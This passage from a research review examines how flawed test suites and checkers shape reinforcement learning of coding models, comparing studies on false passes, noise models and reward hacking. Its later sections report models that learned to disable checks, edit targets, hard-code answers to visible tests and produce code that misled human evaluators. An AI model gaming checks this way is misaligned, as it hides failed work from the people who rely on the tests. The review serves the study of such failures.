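The main results use the smallest learning rate whose final reward is within 0.001 of the best. With the shared wrong answer, that rate was 0.001, but a rate of 0.003 earned practically the same reward. At 0.003 the false share rose in all ten runs, and someone choosing between the two rates by reward alone would have had no warning of this. At a rate of 0.01, even isolated wrong answers spread, and true accuracy in that condition was only 27.5%.

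Shared wrong answers did better than isolated ones at every learning rate where training worked, and also with a different optimizer and with GRPO. In the GRPO runs, the false share fell by 0.103 with isolated wrong answers and rose by 0.663 with a shared one. Whether the false share rises or falls is much less reliable than this ranking, because it depends on the step size.

To test whether shared parameters were the cause, the team trained a separate copy of the same starting transformer on each prompt. The false share then hardly depended on how many prompts accepted the same wrong answer. When all prompts accepted the same wrong answer, the copies' false share fell by 0.090, and their accuracy was 95.9%. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the architecture and starting point were the same.

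Adding a KL penalty brought the model back toward the filter, as the theory predicts, because the penalty preserves the starting model's mix, including its false passes. With isolated wrong answers and β = 0.3, the false share stayed at its starting value, whereas training without the penalty had reduced it. True accuracy fell from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The last experiment compared two repairs to a checker that accepted two wrong answers on every prompt, one common to all prompts and one specific to each. The first repair removed the common wrong answer and the second removed all the specific ones. Each eliminated 64 errors, so an audit that counts errors would rate them equally. After training at a learning rate of 0.001, true accuracy was 98.7% with the first repair and 90.9% with the second. At 0.003, the gap was 38 points, with a 95% interval from 22 to 55. The average reward was at least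 0.973 in every case, so it barely reflected the difference. Moya and colleagues prove more generally that, if correct answers always pass, nobody can tell from the prompts, answers and rewards of a training run whether any accepted answers are wrong without outside information, such as an extended test suite.

It is unclear how much of this applies to code. Li and colleagues planted the wrong answers, and a shared mistake in their setting was the same two digits. The nearest equivalent in programming would be a habit such as ignoring duplicates or empty lists, which looks different in every program. The updates might carry over less well between such programs than between identical strings.

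### Random errors and fixed gaps

Some studies model reward errors differently and conclude, more reassuringly, that the errors slow training but don't change its end result.

Rad and colleagues assume that the checker makes its mistakes by chance. Every wrong program passes with probability f, and every correct one fails with probability g, independently each time. The outcome then depends on *Youden's index*, a standard measure of how informative a test is:

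J = 1 − f − g

J is the expected reward of a correct program minus that of a wrong one. If J is positive, correct programs earn more on average and wrong ones eventually disappear. If J is zero, training drifts without improving. If J is negative, wrong programs replace correct ones. According to Rad and colleagues, a lower J slows learning but doesn't change the end result, as long as J stays positive.

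Rad and colleagues tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, on 10,239 Python tasks and flipping some of the test verdicts at random. The model solved 12.8% of 594 held-out tasks before training and 20.8% after training with unaltered verdicts. With f at 20% and g at 10%, it solved 18.6%. With J at 0.3, it solved 16.0% if all the errors were rejections of correct programs and 14.6% if all were false passes. At J = 0 it solved 13.4%, and at J = −0.1 it fell to 0.16%. The switch around J = 0 is clear, but they acknowledge that the runs were too short to show whether models trained with noisy verdicts would eventually have caught up with the one trained on unaltered verdicts.

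A fixed test suite doesn't meet this assumption, since it gives the same wrong program the same verdict every time. In the one-task example, f starts at 7.1% and g is zero, so J is 0.93, and a model of random errors predicts that wrong programs will disappear. Under the filter result, 14.3% of them remain forever. The two results agree if f can change. As training removes the failing programs, f rises to 100% and J falls to zero, and at that point Rad and colleagues' equation also predicts no further progress. Rad and colleagues note that the error rates may drift in practice, but they held the rates constant in their experiments.

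Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, also studied random errors. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 MBPP tasks. In their main experiment, each time a task came up, they inverted the test results for its whole group of programs with a chosen probability. On 90 other tasks, the average reward stayed within 1 point of error-free training with up to 20% noise, and within about 2 points at 30%. The uncertainty is larger than these differences. At 20% noise, the 95% interval runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

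This tolerance arises because inverting a whole group turns every advantage A into −A. If that happens with probability ε, the average advantage is (1 − 2ε)A, which has the correct sign as long as ε is below one half. Plesner and colleagues state that these experiments don't cover a checker's persistent blind spots. Their error-free baseline also uses MBPP's own three tests per task, so a program that exploits a gap in those tests counts as correct both in training and in the final scores. The experiment therefore couldn't have detected the false passes at issue here. The same is true of the coding experiments by Rad and colleagues, who treat a finite test suite as the truth and acknowledge that it's imperfect.

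In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) study errors that depend on the answer itself. They call an error *random* if, given whether the answer is correct, it is independent of both the question and the answer, and *systematic* otherwise. Gaps in a test suite are systematic by this definition. The team used sums of decimal numbers instead of code so that they could reliably tell which answers were correct, and they planted specific flaws in the checker. The table gives the true accuracy on new questions after training.

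| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Before training, the models scored 20.6% and 16.2% when sampled the same way, so all but the last checker led to large real improvements. But the systematic flaws reduced the gains far more than random errors that let half of all wrong answers pass.

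Accepting near misses is probably the closest of these to a weak test suite, which also tends to pass programs that are almost right. Under this rule, f rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, and learning stalled because almost every answer earned the reward. Each question appeared only once in training, so the model exploited the flaw on questions it had never seen. This is direct evidence that false passes can carry over to held-out tasks, at least when the same flaw affects all of them.

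The word rules show why similar flaws can have such different outcomes. A model can add "Certainly" to a properly worked answer, but to produce "python", the models began writing code with made-up output in place of the correct method. The initial error rate predicted the damage poorly. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer let through fewer answers at the start than accepting them on both sides, yet it led to worse results. When the "python" rule applied only half the time, the models did not exploit it, and training was close to normal.

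Some systematic flaws are less harmful. When the checker accepted wrong answers whose length fell within a certain range, f mostly stayed below 30% and the flaw only delayed training, apparently because the models had trouble learning to hit the range. Rejecting correct answers also mostly just delayed training, since the models learned to avoid whatever triggered the rejection.

Like the gaps in a real test suite, the planted flaws recur every time. But one simple rule works on every question, whereas the gaps in a suite vary from task to task. Most suites are therefore probably closer to the condition in which Li and colleagues gave each prompt its own wrong answer, where false passes became rarer. They suggest that this difference might explain why Zhang's results on ordinary weak tests conflict with those from Countdown-Code, an environment where a single trick works on every task. They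 also note that nobody has yet measured how widely mistakes are shared in either setting.

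## An experiment that trained the same models on weak and on stronger tests

Li and colleagues planted their wrong answers, so their experiment can't show what happens with a real weak test suite. Zhang tested that case by training small models on MBPP tasks under two rewards, one from the original tests and one from the extra tests in MBPP+. The models trained on the original tests earned more reward but ended up about as good at programming as the others, and the false share of their passes, φ, stayed near its starting value. The main weaknesses of this evidence are that training changed the models very little and that the paper doesn't report false passes on held-out tasks.

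### Two rewards for the same tasks

Zhang took 378 MBPP tasks that have extra tests, trained models on 250 of them, and evaluated the models on the other 128 and the 164 HumanEval tasks. In one arm, a program earned a reward of 1 if it passed the original tests, about 3 per task. In the other arm, it had to pass the extra tests, about 105 per task. The tasks, random seeds and amount of training were the same in both arms, so any systematic difference between the resulting models comes from the tests.

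The extra tests replaced the original ones instead of adding to them. On 313 of the 378 tasks, the two sets have no test in common, so a program can pass all the extra tests but fail an original one. This happened with 1.25% of the rewarded programs in the stronger-test arm.

Zhang repeated the experiment with three models, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. All three had already been trained to follow instructions, so the experiment measures what reinforcement learning adds to such a model. It can't show how a model trained only to predict text would compare.

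Each model had five runs per arm. Each run lasted 400 GRPO steps, with groups of eight programs and no KL penalty. The paper's counts imply that a run produced 6,400 programs, or two groups per step. There were 250 training tasks, so each run used each task only about three times.

Before training, Zhang also sampled 16 programs per task from each starting model and ran both sets of tests on them to estimate each task's φ, which the paper calls leakiness.

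### What Zhang decided in advance

Zhang preregistered the experiment, fixing the questions and analyses before seeing the results. The plan set the division of tasks, the number of steps and runs, and a margin of 1.5 percentage points for the main comparison. For the overall verdict to be "benign", the weak-test arm had to trail by less than that margin on held-out tasks, and its φ had to show no upward trend. Zhang added the DeepSeek and Llama models later, again fixing the criteria first, and chose to judge by DeepSeek's results whether the findings had replicated.

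The paper labels its planned results confirmatory and the others exploratory. The held-out comparison, the link between leakiness and later false passes, and a set of longer runs are confirmatory. The audit of which false passes were really wrong and the comparison of the false passes' outputs with the starting models' outputs are exploratory. Much of the support for the paper's claim that training selects existing mistakes comes from comparing these outputs, so the claim is less well supported than the held-out result.

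Zhang had planned to start the main runs only after a blind check of some sample false passes. In 8 of the 24 samples, the verdict depended on properties of the tests and not on the program. In a replacement check, closer inspection overturned 6 of 20 labels. Zhang, who had not yet seen any outcomes, then replaced the small checks with an audit of every false pass in the Qwen runs.

### More reward, similar ability

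With Qwen, 58.79% of the programs in the weak-test arm earned a reward, compared with 50.42% in the stronger-test arm. Nearly all of this 8.37-point difference comes from the grading, since 49.97% of the weak-test arm's programs passed both sets of tests. The weak tests would also have passed some incorrect programs from a model that had never trained on them, so the difference doesn't measure inflation caused by training.

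Zhang scored both arms on the held-out tasks using the extra tests. After 400 steps, the stronger-test arm led by 0.20 points (90% interval −0.42 to 0.74). The one-sided 95% upper bound is 0.75, half the margin. The other two models also stayed within the margin on the full held-out set, although Llama's interval was too wide on the MBPP tasks alone.

The margin was large compared with the small gains from training. Qwen gained 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain. The weak tests therefore probably did not eliminate the benefit of training, but they could have removed a substantial part of it.

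Zhang found a hint that training on the weaker tests lowered scores on the 47 held-out tasks where the original tests had accepted at least one apparently wrong program from the starting model. The stronger-test arm scored 1.60 points higher on these tasks, with an interval from 0.37 to 2.82. With DeepSeek it scored 1.39 points lower, and with Llama it scored higher, but the difference was too uncertain to be much evidence. Because the results were inconsistent, the analysis was exploratory, and five tasks accounted for 60% of the 1.60-point gap, it would be unwise to draw a conclusion from that gap.

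A more basic limitation is that the held-out scores don't measure inflation, because they don't show how many false passes the models wrote on held-out tasks. If training turned 5 of every 100 programs from failures into false passes and changed nothing else, the score on the original tests would rise by 5 points, but the score on the extra tests would stay the same. The gap of 0.20 points is therefore evidence only that rewarding false passes did little damage to the models' ability.

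The data for that measurement may exist for DeepSeek and Llama. Zhang ran both sets of tests on these models' held-out programs to check a different scoring rule, and an appendix mentions released tables that sort programs by whether they passed each set. One cell of such a table would count the programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. The paper reports none of these counts, before or after training. For Qwen, Zhang kept neither the individual held-out programs nor the final models.

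### False passes before and during training

The closest thing to a before-and-after comparison comes mainly from the training tasks. Of the starting model's programs that passed the original tests, 15.30% failed the extra tests. While Qwen was training on the original tests, this share was 14.5% in the first quarter of the run and 15.2% in the last quarter, with no clear trend.

These figures are all values of φ, whereas the paper's 8.82% is a share of all programs (2,821 out of 32,000). One passage of the paper states that 82.4% of the programs that passed the original tests also passed the extra tests, which would put φ at 17.6%. But the pooled counts give 15.0% (2,821 of the roughly 18,800 programs that passed the original tests). The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

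The comparison between 15.30% and the later figures is informal. The paper doesn't test the difference, and the figures may cover different tasks because Zhang also sampled the starting model on held-out tasks. The comparison is still strong evidence against a large increase, because if training had doubled φ, the figure for the last quarter of the run would have been about 30% instead of 15%.

As in the filter result, inflation can grow while φ stays constant. In longer runs with DeepSeek, described below, the share of correct passes rose by about 6 points over 800 steps. Suppose it went from 35% to 41% while φ stayed at 15.4%. Inflation would then grow only slightly, from 6.4 to 7.5 points, and so would f, from 9.8% to 12.6%. On the held-out tasks, where Qwen gained only about 2 points, a constant φ of 15% would add about a third of a point to its inflation, which an experiment of this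 size could easily fail to detect.

The false passes were concentrated on a minority of tasks, and the starting models' samples predicted which ones. The Spearman correlation between a task's leakiness before training and its φ during training was 0.80 for Qwen, 0.81 for DeepSeek and 0.70 for Llama, where 1 means that both measures rank the tasks in the same order and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. Adjusting for task difficulty barely changed Qwen's correlation. On the 77 training tasks where the starting Qwen model had produced an apparent false pass, 45.9% of the rewarded programs were false passes, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

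Programs from the training runs exposed gaps in the tests of 74 tasks for which the initial samples had shown no false passes. Zhang attributes this to the small number of initial samples. That is plausible, because the five runs together produced about 128 programs per task, compared with 16 initially, and would turn up rarer mistakes even if the model hadn't changed. But 16 samples are then too few to establish that a model never made a given mistake before training.

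### How many false passes were really wrong

So far, a false pass has meant a program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones. Zhang then classified all 2,821 false passes from the Qwen runs under written rules for each task. Only 1,342 (47.57%) were verifiably wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the false passes cluster on a few tasks.

Most of the rest failed because of errors in the extra tests. One task asks for the length of the longest run of uppercase letters. The reference solution used to produce the expected answers has a bug, so 48 of the task's 102 extra tests have wrong answers. For "Aaa", for example, the expected answer is 0 instead of 1. Another task specifies an integer input, but three of its tests supply decimal numbers such as 1000000.0, which crash a correct program. Faulty tests caused all 97 apparent false passes on that task.

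Other failures came from ambiguous descriptions. One task involves removing names that begin with a lowercase letter, but its reference solution also checks the remaining letters, a requirement missing from the description. Another task, on balanced brackets, includes a test with an empty string, but it is unclear from the description whether an empty string is balanced. The remaining failures were programs that gave the right answers but ran too slowly on the large inputs in the extra tests.

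The share of confirmed mistakes fell from 68.84% to 59.91% and then to 47.57% as Zhang refined the rules. Each new rule could only remove programs from the count of mistakes, so the share could not rise. The final figure may still be somewhat too high if the tests have other undiscovered faults. It also depends on one person's judgments about what each description requires.

The table combines Zhang's counts for the weak-test arms of the three models. The column "φ by extra tests" counts every failure on the extra tests as a false pass, while "φ after audit" counts only confirmed mistakes.

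| Model | Passed original tests | φ by extra tests | Confirmed wrong | φ after audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 58.8% | 15.0% | 1,342 of 2,821 | 7.1% |
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 43.5% | 15.4% | 976 of 2,151 | 7.0% |
| Llama 1B | 42.3% | 16.1% | 1,366 of 2,176 | 10.1% |

Llama's figure is the least reliable because Zhang spent the least effort finding faults in the tests for its programs. For Qwen, confirmed false passes were 4.2% of all programs, less than half the 8.82% rate based on the raw verdicts.

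The paper has no equally careful audit of the starting models. It excludes some faulty tests, which lowers their φ from 15.30% to 13.71%. This adjustment removed only a tenth of the false passes, while the audit of the training runs removed more than half, so the two almost certainly used different rules. The gap between 13.71% and 7.1% therefore doesn't show that training halved φ.

### Did training teach new mistakes?

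Zhang concludes that training selected mistakes the models already made rather than teaching them new ones. The best evidence is a comparison on 11 tasks where false passes recurred. Zhang identified the characteristic wrong output on each task, sampled new programs from the three starting models, and kept only those that passed the original tests and failed the extra ones. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the wrong output was at least as common among these new programs as among the false passes from the training runs. Pooling the models' samples differently gave 7 of 11, and leaving out very small samples gave 10 of 11.

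Many of these outputs weren't really wrong. The 11 tasks include all five described above, and on those the audit found that most or all of Qwen's false passes weren't real errors. For example, when the tests require an incorrect answer, a model will unsurprisingly give the same "wrong" output before and after training. Without those five tasks, the result is 5 out of 6, which still favors Zhang's conclusion but comes from only six tasks.

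This comparison also covers only false passes and tests only whether their outputs are familiar. It would not detect training that made a familiar mistake far more common, so the evidence against growth in false passes has to come from the trends during training.

The reward could have made the mistakes more common. In 11.9% of Qwen's groups with at least one passing program, every program that passed was a false pass. The figures for DeepSeek and Llama were 13.7% and 13.9%. If two of eight programs pass and both are wrong, each of them gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failing program gets −0.25, so the update favors only the false passes. On tasks where all of the starting model's passing samples had been false passes, only 14.9% of the groups with mixed results contained a program that passed both sets of tests.

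Zhang ran a preregistered continuation to see whether growth would appear later, with new 800-step runs of DeepSeek and Llama, three per arm. The main measure was the share of groups in which only false passes earned a reward. It changed by −0.01 points per 100 steps in both models, with an interval from −0.33 to 0.31 for DeepSeek and from −0.77 to 0.75 for Llama. φ had no clear trend in either model, and correct passes increased in both.

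Only the DeepSeek runs had adequate statistical power. They had an 80% chance of detecting a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or 3.4 points over the whole run. The Llama runs had only about a 37% chance of detecting a total rise of 4 points. The continuation didn't include Qwen and used the same 250 tasks, so it is good evidence against rapid growth only for one small model on one set of tasks.

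When Zhang applied the audit rules to these longer runs, the share of Llama's passes that were truly wrong fell by 0.25 points per 100 steps. Most of the fall came early, while the model was learning to pass more tasks, and an increase in correct passes was enough to explain it. Greater ability lowered φ slightly here, as the more optimistic view predicts, but it did not eliminate false passes.

Zhang also looked for changes too small to appear in the sampled programs, by measuring whether training had raised the probability of false passes more than that of correct ones. Among programs of similar length, there was no clear difference in DeepSeek or Llama, though the measurement could detect only differences larger than 0.001 to 0.0024 in log-probability per token (a token is a word or part of one). Over 100 tokens, differences of that size would make one kind of program about 10% to 27%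 more likely relative to the other. The measurement therefore rules out a large shift toward false passes but would miss a modest one.

A search for signs of deliberate cheating found none. On the task with the most persistent false passes, the 55 programs confirmed to be wrong were all different, so the model wasn't repeating one that had passed. In these runs, training mostly rewarded unintentional errors that the models would have made anyway. But the models saw each task only about three times and gained only 2 points, so they had little chance to learn to cheat.

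### A run in which weak tests preceded a collapse

A year earlier, researchers at Nvidia had reported a much worse outcome in *AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025). They trained models with 7 and 14 billion parameters that already imitated the reasoning of a larger model, DeepSeek-R1. Their main set for code had 8,520 contest problems, with tests they selected to cover edge cases and very large inputs. Training on these problems raised the smaller model's score on LiveCodeBench from 44.4% to 51.8%, and the larger model's from 58.6% to 61.1%.

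In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues mixed in problems with weaker tests. Some came from the training set of DeepCoder, another coding-model project, in which they had found programs that passed all the selected tests but failed the official ones. Partway through training, accuracy on the evaluation set suddenly dropped. They suspect that the model had learned to ignore corner cases or to write brute-force solutions, which try every possibility and take too long on large inputs. The stronger tests in the evaluation set would reject either kind of program.

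This is weaker evidence than Zhang's about the effect of the tests themselves. Zhang changed the tests and kept the problems, whereas Chen and colleagues added new problems, which may have differed in difficulty or had other faults. For example, the unfiltered data could have included problems whose tests rejected correct programs. In a companion experiment, adding problems whose tests did this, or might have, made progress stop early. In the text, Chen and colleagues don't give the size of the drop or mention repeated runs, so an unstable run could also have caused it.

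They also didn't report how the damaged model scored on weak tests. If it had learned to skip corner cases, its weak-test score would have fallen less than its strong-test score, or even risen, which would have been a clear case of training increasing inflation. The published result shows a loss of ability but not the size of the inflation.

### What could explain the difference

Chen and colleagues trained their models much more than Zhang did. They used batches of 128 with at least eight programs per problem. If the 128 refers to problems, each step used at least 1,024 programs, so the 6,400 programs in one of Zhang's runs would make up about six steps at most. Chen and colleagues also trained until the model stopped improving, and allowed 24,000 or more tokens per answer, compared with Zhang's 640. A habit that needs many updates to spread would have had time to spread in their runs but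 not in Zhang's.

The kind of mistake may matter more. Brute force is a single habit that works on any contest problem whose tests use only small inputs. In the multiplication experiment by Li and colleagues, a mistake that worked on every prompt survived much better than mistakes that each worked on one. Zhang's false passes were closer to the second kind, because they depended on details of particular tasks, such as an unusual input or an ambiguous description. Zhang's audit also didn't count programs as wrong if their only fault was being slow, so it would not have caught brute force.

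A habit also does more damage if it replaces the correct method. In Egashira and colleagues' decimal sums, progress merely leveled off when the checker accepted near misses, because a model still has to work out the sum to get close. Performance collapsed when the rewarded habit replaced the calculation. Brute force similarly replaces the search for an efficient algorithm, while forgetting to handle an empty list leaves the rest of the program intact. This explanation fits both outcomes, but nobody has tested it on code by varying the type of gap in a test suite while keeping the problems the same.

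Other training runs suggest that larger models and harder problems aren't enough to cause a collapse. *Klear-CodeTest* (2025), which generates tests for contest problems, trained Qwen3-4B once with existing tests and once with its own. It reports a LiveCodeBench score of 54.1% before training, 57.3% after training with the existing tests and 59.1% after training with the new ones. The gain from the weaker, existing tests was about two-thirds as large as the gain from the new ones. The problems differed slightly between the two runs, because each used 3,000 problems chosen after dropping those that the model never solved under that run's tests.

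The results in *CodeContests-O* (2026) are similar. A supervised 7-billion-parameter model that scored 25.05% on LiveCodeBench improved with each of three test collections, though by only 1.5 points with one and 4.6 with another. The largest gain came from the project's own tests. *HARDTESTGEN* (2025), which produced the collection with the smallest gain, had reported that tests better at catching subtle bugs lead to better models. Such comparisons usually come from the makers of the winning tests, so they should count for less than a neutral comparison.

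In *CodeContests+*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model once with the original tests of a large contest collection and once with their improved version. The improved tests led to scores 0.7 to 2.6 points higher, depending on problem difficulty. But on each of more than 4,000 problems, the original tests had rejected at least nine in ten correct submissions. A model can't learn much from a problem if almost every correct answer fails, so the gain may have come mainly from removing those rejections rather than from reducing false passes.

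*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026; a different Zhang) is the study most like Zhang's, but with a larger model and longer tasks. The team trained a 9-billion-parameter agent to fix reported bugs in real software projects. They counted a passing fix as a false pass only if two language models judged it incorrect and a script showed that it broke something that had worked before. By this cautious standard, 26.1% of the distinct passing fixes were false passes, and another 37.3% were undetermined.

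They then turned the scripts into 493 new tests and trained agents on the same 512 tasks, three times with the new tests and three times without. On the tasks that had new tests, training reward was 13 points lower in the runs that used them. But rescoring the other runs' fixes with the new tests lowered their reward by about as much, so the agents that had been rewarded for these mistakes were making them about as often as the agents that hadn't. Scores on two held-out benchmarks didn't differ detectably either.

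This supports Zhang's finding in a setting closer to practical use, and it makes it less likely that small models and short tasks explain the lack of harm. Training was again modest, at 80 steps and two and a half passes through the tasks. The new tests also caught only about a quarter of the known false passes. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared a weak suite with a slightly less weak one, and most of those false passes still earned rewards under both.

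## How training can teach a model to exploit tests

Zhang found no increase in false passes during training, and the wrong programs that passed contained ordinary mistakes. A false pass can also come from a program written only to satisfy the check, and several experiments have taught models to write such programs by rewarding them for passing.

### Mistakes and exploits

The sorting program for the second-largest value was a real attempt at the task that mishandled duplicates by mistake. An *exploit*, by contrast, passes the check without a real attempt at the task, which researchers often call *reward hacking*. The simplest exploit is *hard-coding*, or writing a program that returns the expected answers for known test inputs. Other exploits change the tests or the problem.

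Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) show both kinds in *Countdown-Code*, in programs written by models they trained. One LeetCode solution sorted a list and limited the step between neighboring values, as the problem required, but omitted a rule about the first value. It passed the three tests that the model could see, and the team classed it as an ordinary bug. Another program was supposed to find the largest divisor of *n* smaller than *n*. It returned 1 for every input, which was correct for both visible tests, and the model wrote in a comment that this was to make the test pass.

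A pass rate counts these two programs the same way, but they inflate scores under different conditions. Hard-coding only works if the model knows or can guess the test inputs, and changing the tests only works if the model can edit them. If the model can't access the scoring tests and they use inputs it hasn't seen, most exploits fail and don't inflate the score. A program with an ordinary mistake can still pass, because that doesn't require access to the tests. The same model's score can therefore be badly inflated in one setup and accurate in another, even on the same tasks.

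### An early experiment with two easy tests

The best-known early evidence comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024). RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a model learns from people's ratings. Despite the title, the programming experiment used tests instead, because the team didn't have enough ratings. Human evaluators in a pilot study had written an average of 2.4 simple tests to check a program, so the team used a very weak suite, rewarding a program if it passed the two easiest of about 34 tests for its task.

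The starting model was a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Coder trained with supervised learning to imitate reference solutions. Ten students with Python experience judged programs written by this model and by the version trained further with reinforcement learning, without knowing which model had written them. They had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. Wen and colleagues counted a program as correct if it passed the full set of tests.

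The evaluators approved 14.3 percentage points more of the trained model's programs, although its true success rate had barely changed. On tasks that both models got wrong, they approved 29.6% of the supervised model's programs and 47.9% of the trained model's. These percentages are false-pass rates (f), with people as the checkers. Both cover the same tasks, so the rise can't be due to the trained model failing on different ones.

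The trained model's wrong programs could pass all three to five of an evaluator's tests, which the model had never seen, while the supervised model's wrong programs typically failed the first test. Wen and colleagues give examples of this but don't count how often it happened. The evaluators also read the code, and the trained model's programs were harder to follow, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow. The rise from 29.6% to 47.9% therefore combines the effects of passing more tests and being harder to read.

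A reward for passing two easy tests favors any program that works on simple inputs, and the evaluators also tried mostly simple inputs, so these results could have arisen without the model targeting the evaluators' tests. The filter theory predicts that false passes will carry over to new tests with the same gaps as the training tests. When the team instead rewarded only programs that passed every test, true success improved and the evaluators' false-pass rate rose much less.

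Later work has weakened this evidence. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that training had cut off much of the text the models needed. This mostly affected a separate experiment on questions about long stories. When they repaired one version of that experiment and switched to a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign of reward hacking.

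Chandna and colleagues did not rerun the programming experiment, but it had similar faults. Training cut off 30% to 35% of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. They suggest that the token limit may have encouraged dense programs that are hard to read. If the runs that rewarded passing every test had the same limits, as seems likely, these limits alone can't explain why the programs from those runs misled the evaluators less. But the size of the effect is doubtful, because a model that can't see the whole task may be more likely to learn only to pass easy tests.

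### Countdown-Code, stage by stage

Khalifa and colleagues built Countdown-Code to make exploits easy to recognize. In each task, the model gets a few numbers and a target, and must write an arithmetic expression that uses each number once and equals the target. It receives a file for its answer and a file containing the check, and may edit both. It earns the main reward if the check passes. The team separately determines whether the expression solves the original problem, and counts an exploit when the check passes but the expression does not solve the problem.

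They first applied reinforcement learning directly to eight models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Most were already instruction-tuned, so "base" in this paper means a model before the team's own training. Two models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the check, while the other six got better at the arithmetic.

The team then added a supervised stage before the reinforcement learning. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the check. When o4-mini couldn't find an answer, it had sometimes passed by disabling the check. These solutions made up about 1.2% of the data, or fewer than 200 examples.

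After the supervised stage, the models hardly ever exploited the check. Once reinforcement learning began, at least four of the six that had resisted started exploiting it. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B reached exploitation rates of 80% to 90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate was 96.3% in a final evaluation. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%, and Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero. If the 96.3% is a share of all attempts, exploitation inflated Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score by about 96 points, and the model solved at most 4% of the problems.

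As a control, the team also removed the exploiting examples from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's supervised data and repeated the reinforcement learning with the same reward and check. Exploits stayed near zero throughout, and the model ended up solving about 78% of the problems. The outcome therefore depended on a small number of supervised examples.

GRPO's method of updating the model explains how so few examples can matter. A model can only learn from an exploit that it writes. If it writes one in 1 of every 100 attempts, about 8% of its groups of eight attempts will contain at least one. On a problem that the model can't solve, the exploit may be the only program in the group to earn a reward, and the update then favors it over the other seven. In the simplified account of shared parameters, training strengthens a habit as long as the share of tasks on which it passes is larger than the pass rate.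 Disabling the check works on every task, so training keeps strengthening that habit until the pass rate reaches 100%. Zhang's false passes lacked this advantage because each depended on a gap in one task's tests.

The supervised data also influenced which exploit the models used. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always disabled the check, as the examples from o4-mini did. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had found an exploit without any examples, changed the target to a number it could reach.

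In another experiment, the team fixed the supervised set at 2,000 examples and varied the share of exploits. Three smaller models all learned to exploit the check with shares of 5%, 10% and 20%, though they started later with 5%. Llama-3.2-3B reached an exploit rate of about 80% with every mixture. Qwen2.5-3B leveled off at about 19% with the 5% mixture, compared with 60% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with no supervised stage. The other 95% of the examples may have taught Qwen2.5-3B to solve enough problems honestly that it had less to gain from exploits. Supervised training can therefore make later exploits more or less common, depending on the examples used.

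### Does the habit carry over to ordinary coding tasks?

Few benchmarks let a model edit the scoring tests, so it matters whether training on Countdown-Code changes behavior on other benchmarks. Khalifa and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, showing the models up to three tests per task and hiding the rest. They then used OpenAI's gpt-5-nano to flag programs that copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers chosen to pass them.

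Among the programs from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that passed the visible tests, the flagged share rose from 0.03 before the team's training to 0.38 after both stages. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, it rose from 0.04 to 0.41. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 0.03 after the supervised stage to 0.17 after reinforcement learning. On harder LeetCode problems, the final shares were between 0.10 and 0.14. The models had learned to disable a check or change a target in Countdown-Code, but on HumanEval they hard-coded answers, so a more general tendency to aim at the tests seems to have carried over.

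The figures depend on a language model's judgment, which the team compared with human labels. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.60 to 0.81 across models and benchmarks. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on HumanEval, kappa was 0.68 before training, with the same label on 75% of programs, and 0.63 afterward, with the same label on 86%. But 75% agreement on a yes-or-no question can't produce a kappa above about 0.53, so either the labels had more than two categories or one of the two numbers from before training is wrong. A rise from 0.03 to 0.38 is probably too large to be a labeling error, but the exact shares are uncertain.

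The flagged share didn't rise mainly because the arithmetic training damaged the model's honest coding. Such damage would raise the share, since it is a share of passing programs. But for every 3 flagged programs there were originally about 97 others that passed, and these would have to fall to about 5 to produce a share of 0.38. The flagged share on HumanEval also fell to as little as 0.15 when the team reduced the reward for exploits in Countdown-Code, which is further evidence that the training caused the rise.

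The usual HumanEval score would not be inflated nearly this much. The instructions in this experiment included the visible tests and stated that only passing them would earn a reward. The hidden tests would reject most hard-coded programs. The risk is greater when the scoring tests are in the task description or an agent can find them in the project's files.

### Logic puzzles with a weak check

The clearest measurement of inflation caused by a training reward comes from logic puzzles. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) used a benchmark whose tasks describe several trains, some heading east and some west. The model must write a logical rule that explains the difference, for example that a train goes east if it has a red car. Like a test suite, a simple check runs the rule and compares its output with the right label for each train. The check has an obvious gap,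 because an answer that just lists the eastbound trains by name also passes.

To catch such answers, the team renames all the trains and cars and checks each answer again. Because a list of names fails this second check while a real rule still passes, the team calls an answer a shortcut if it passes only the first.

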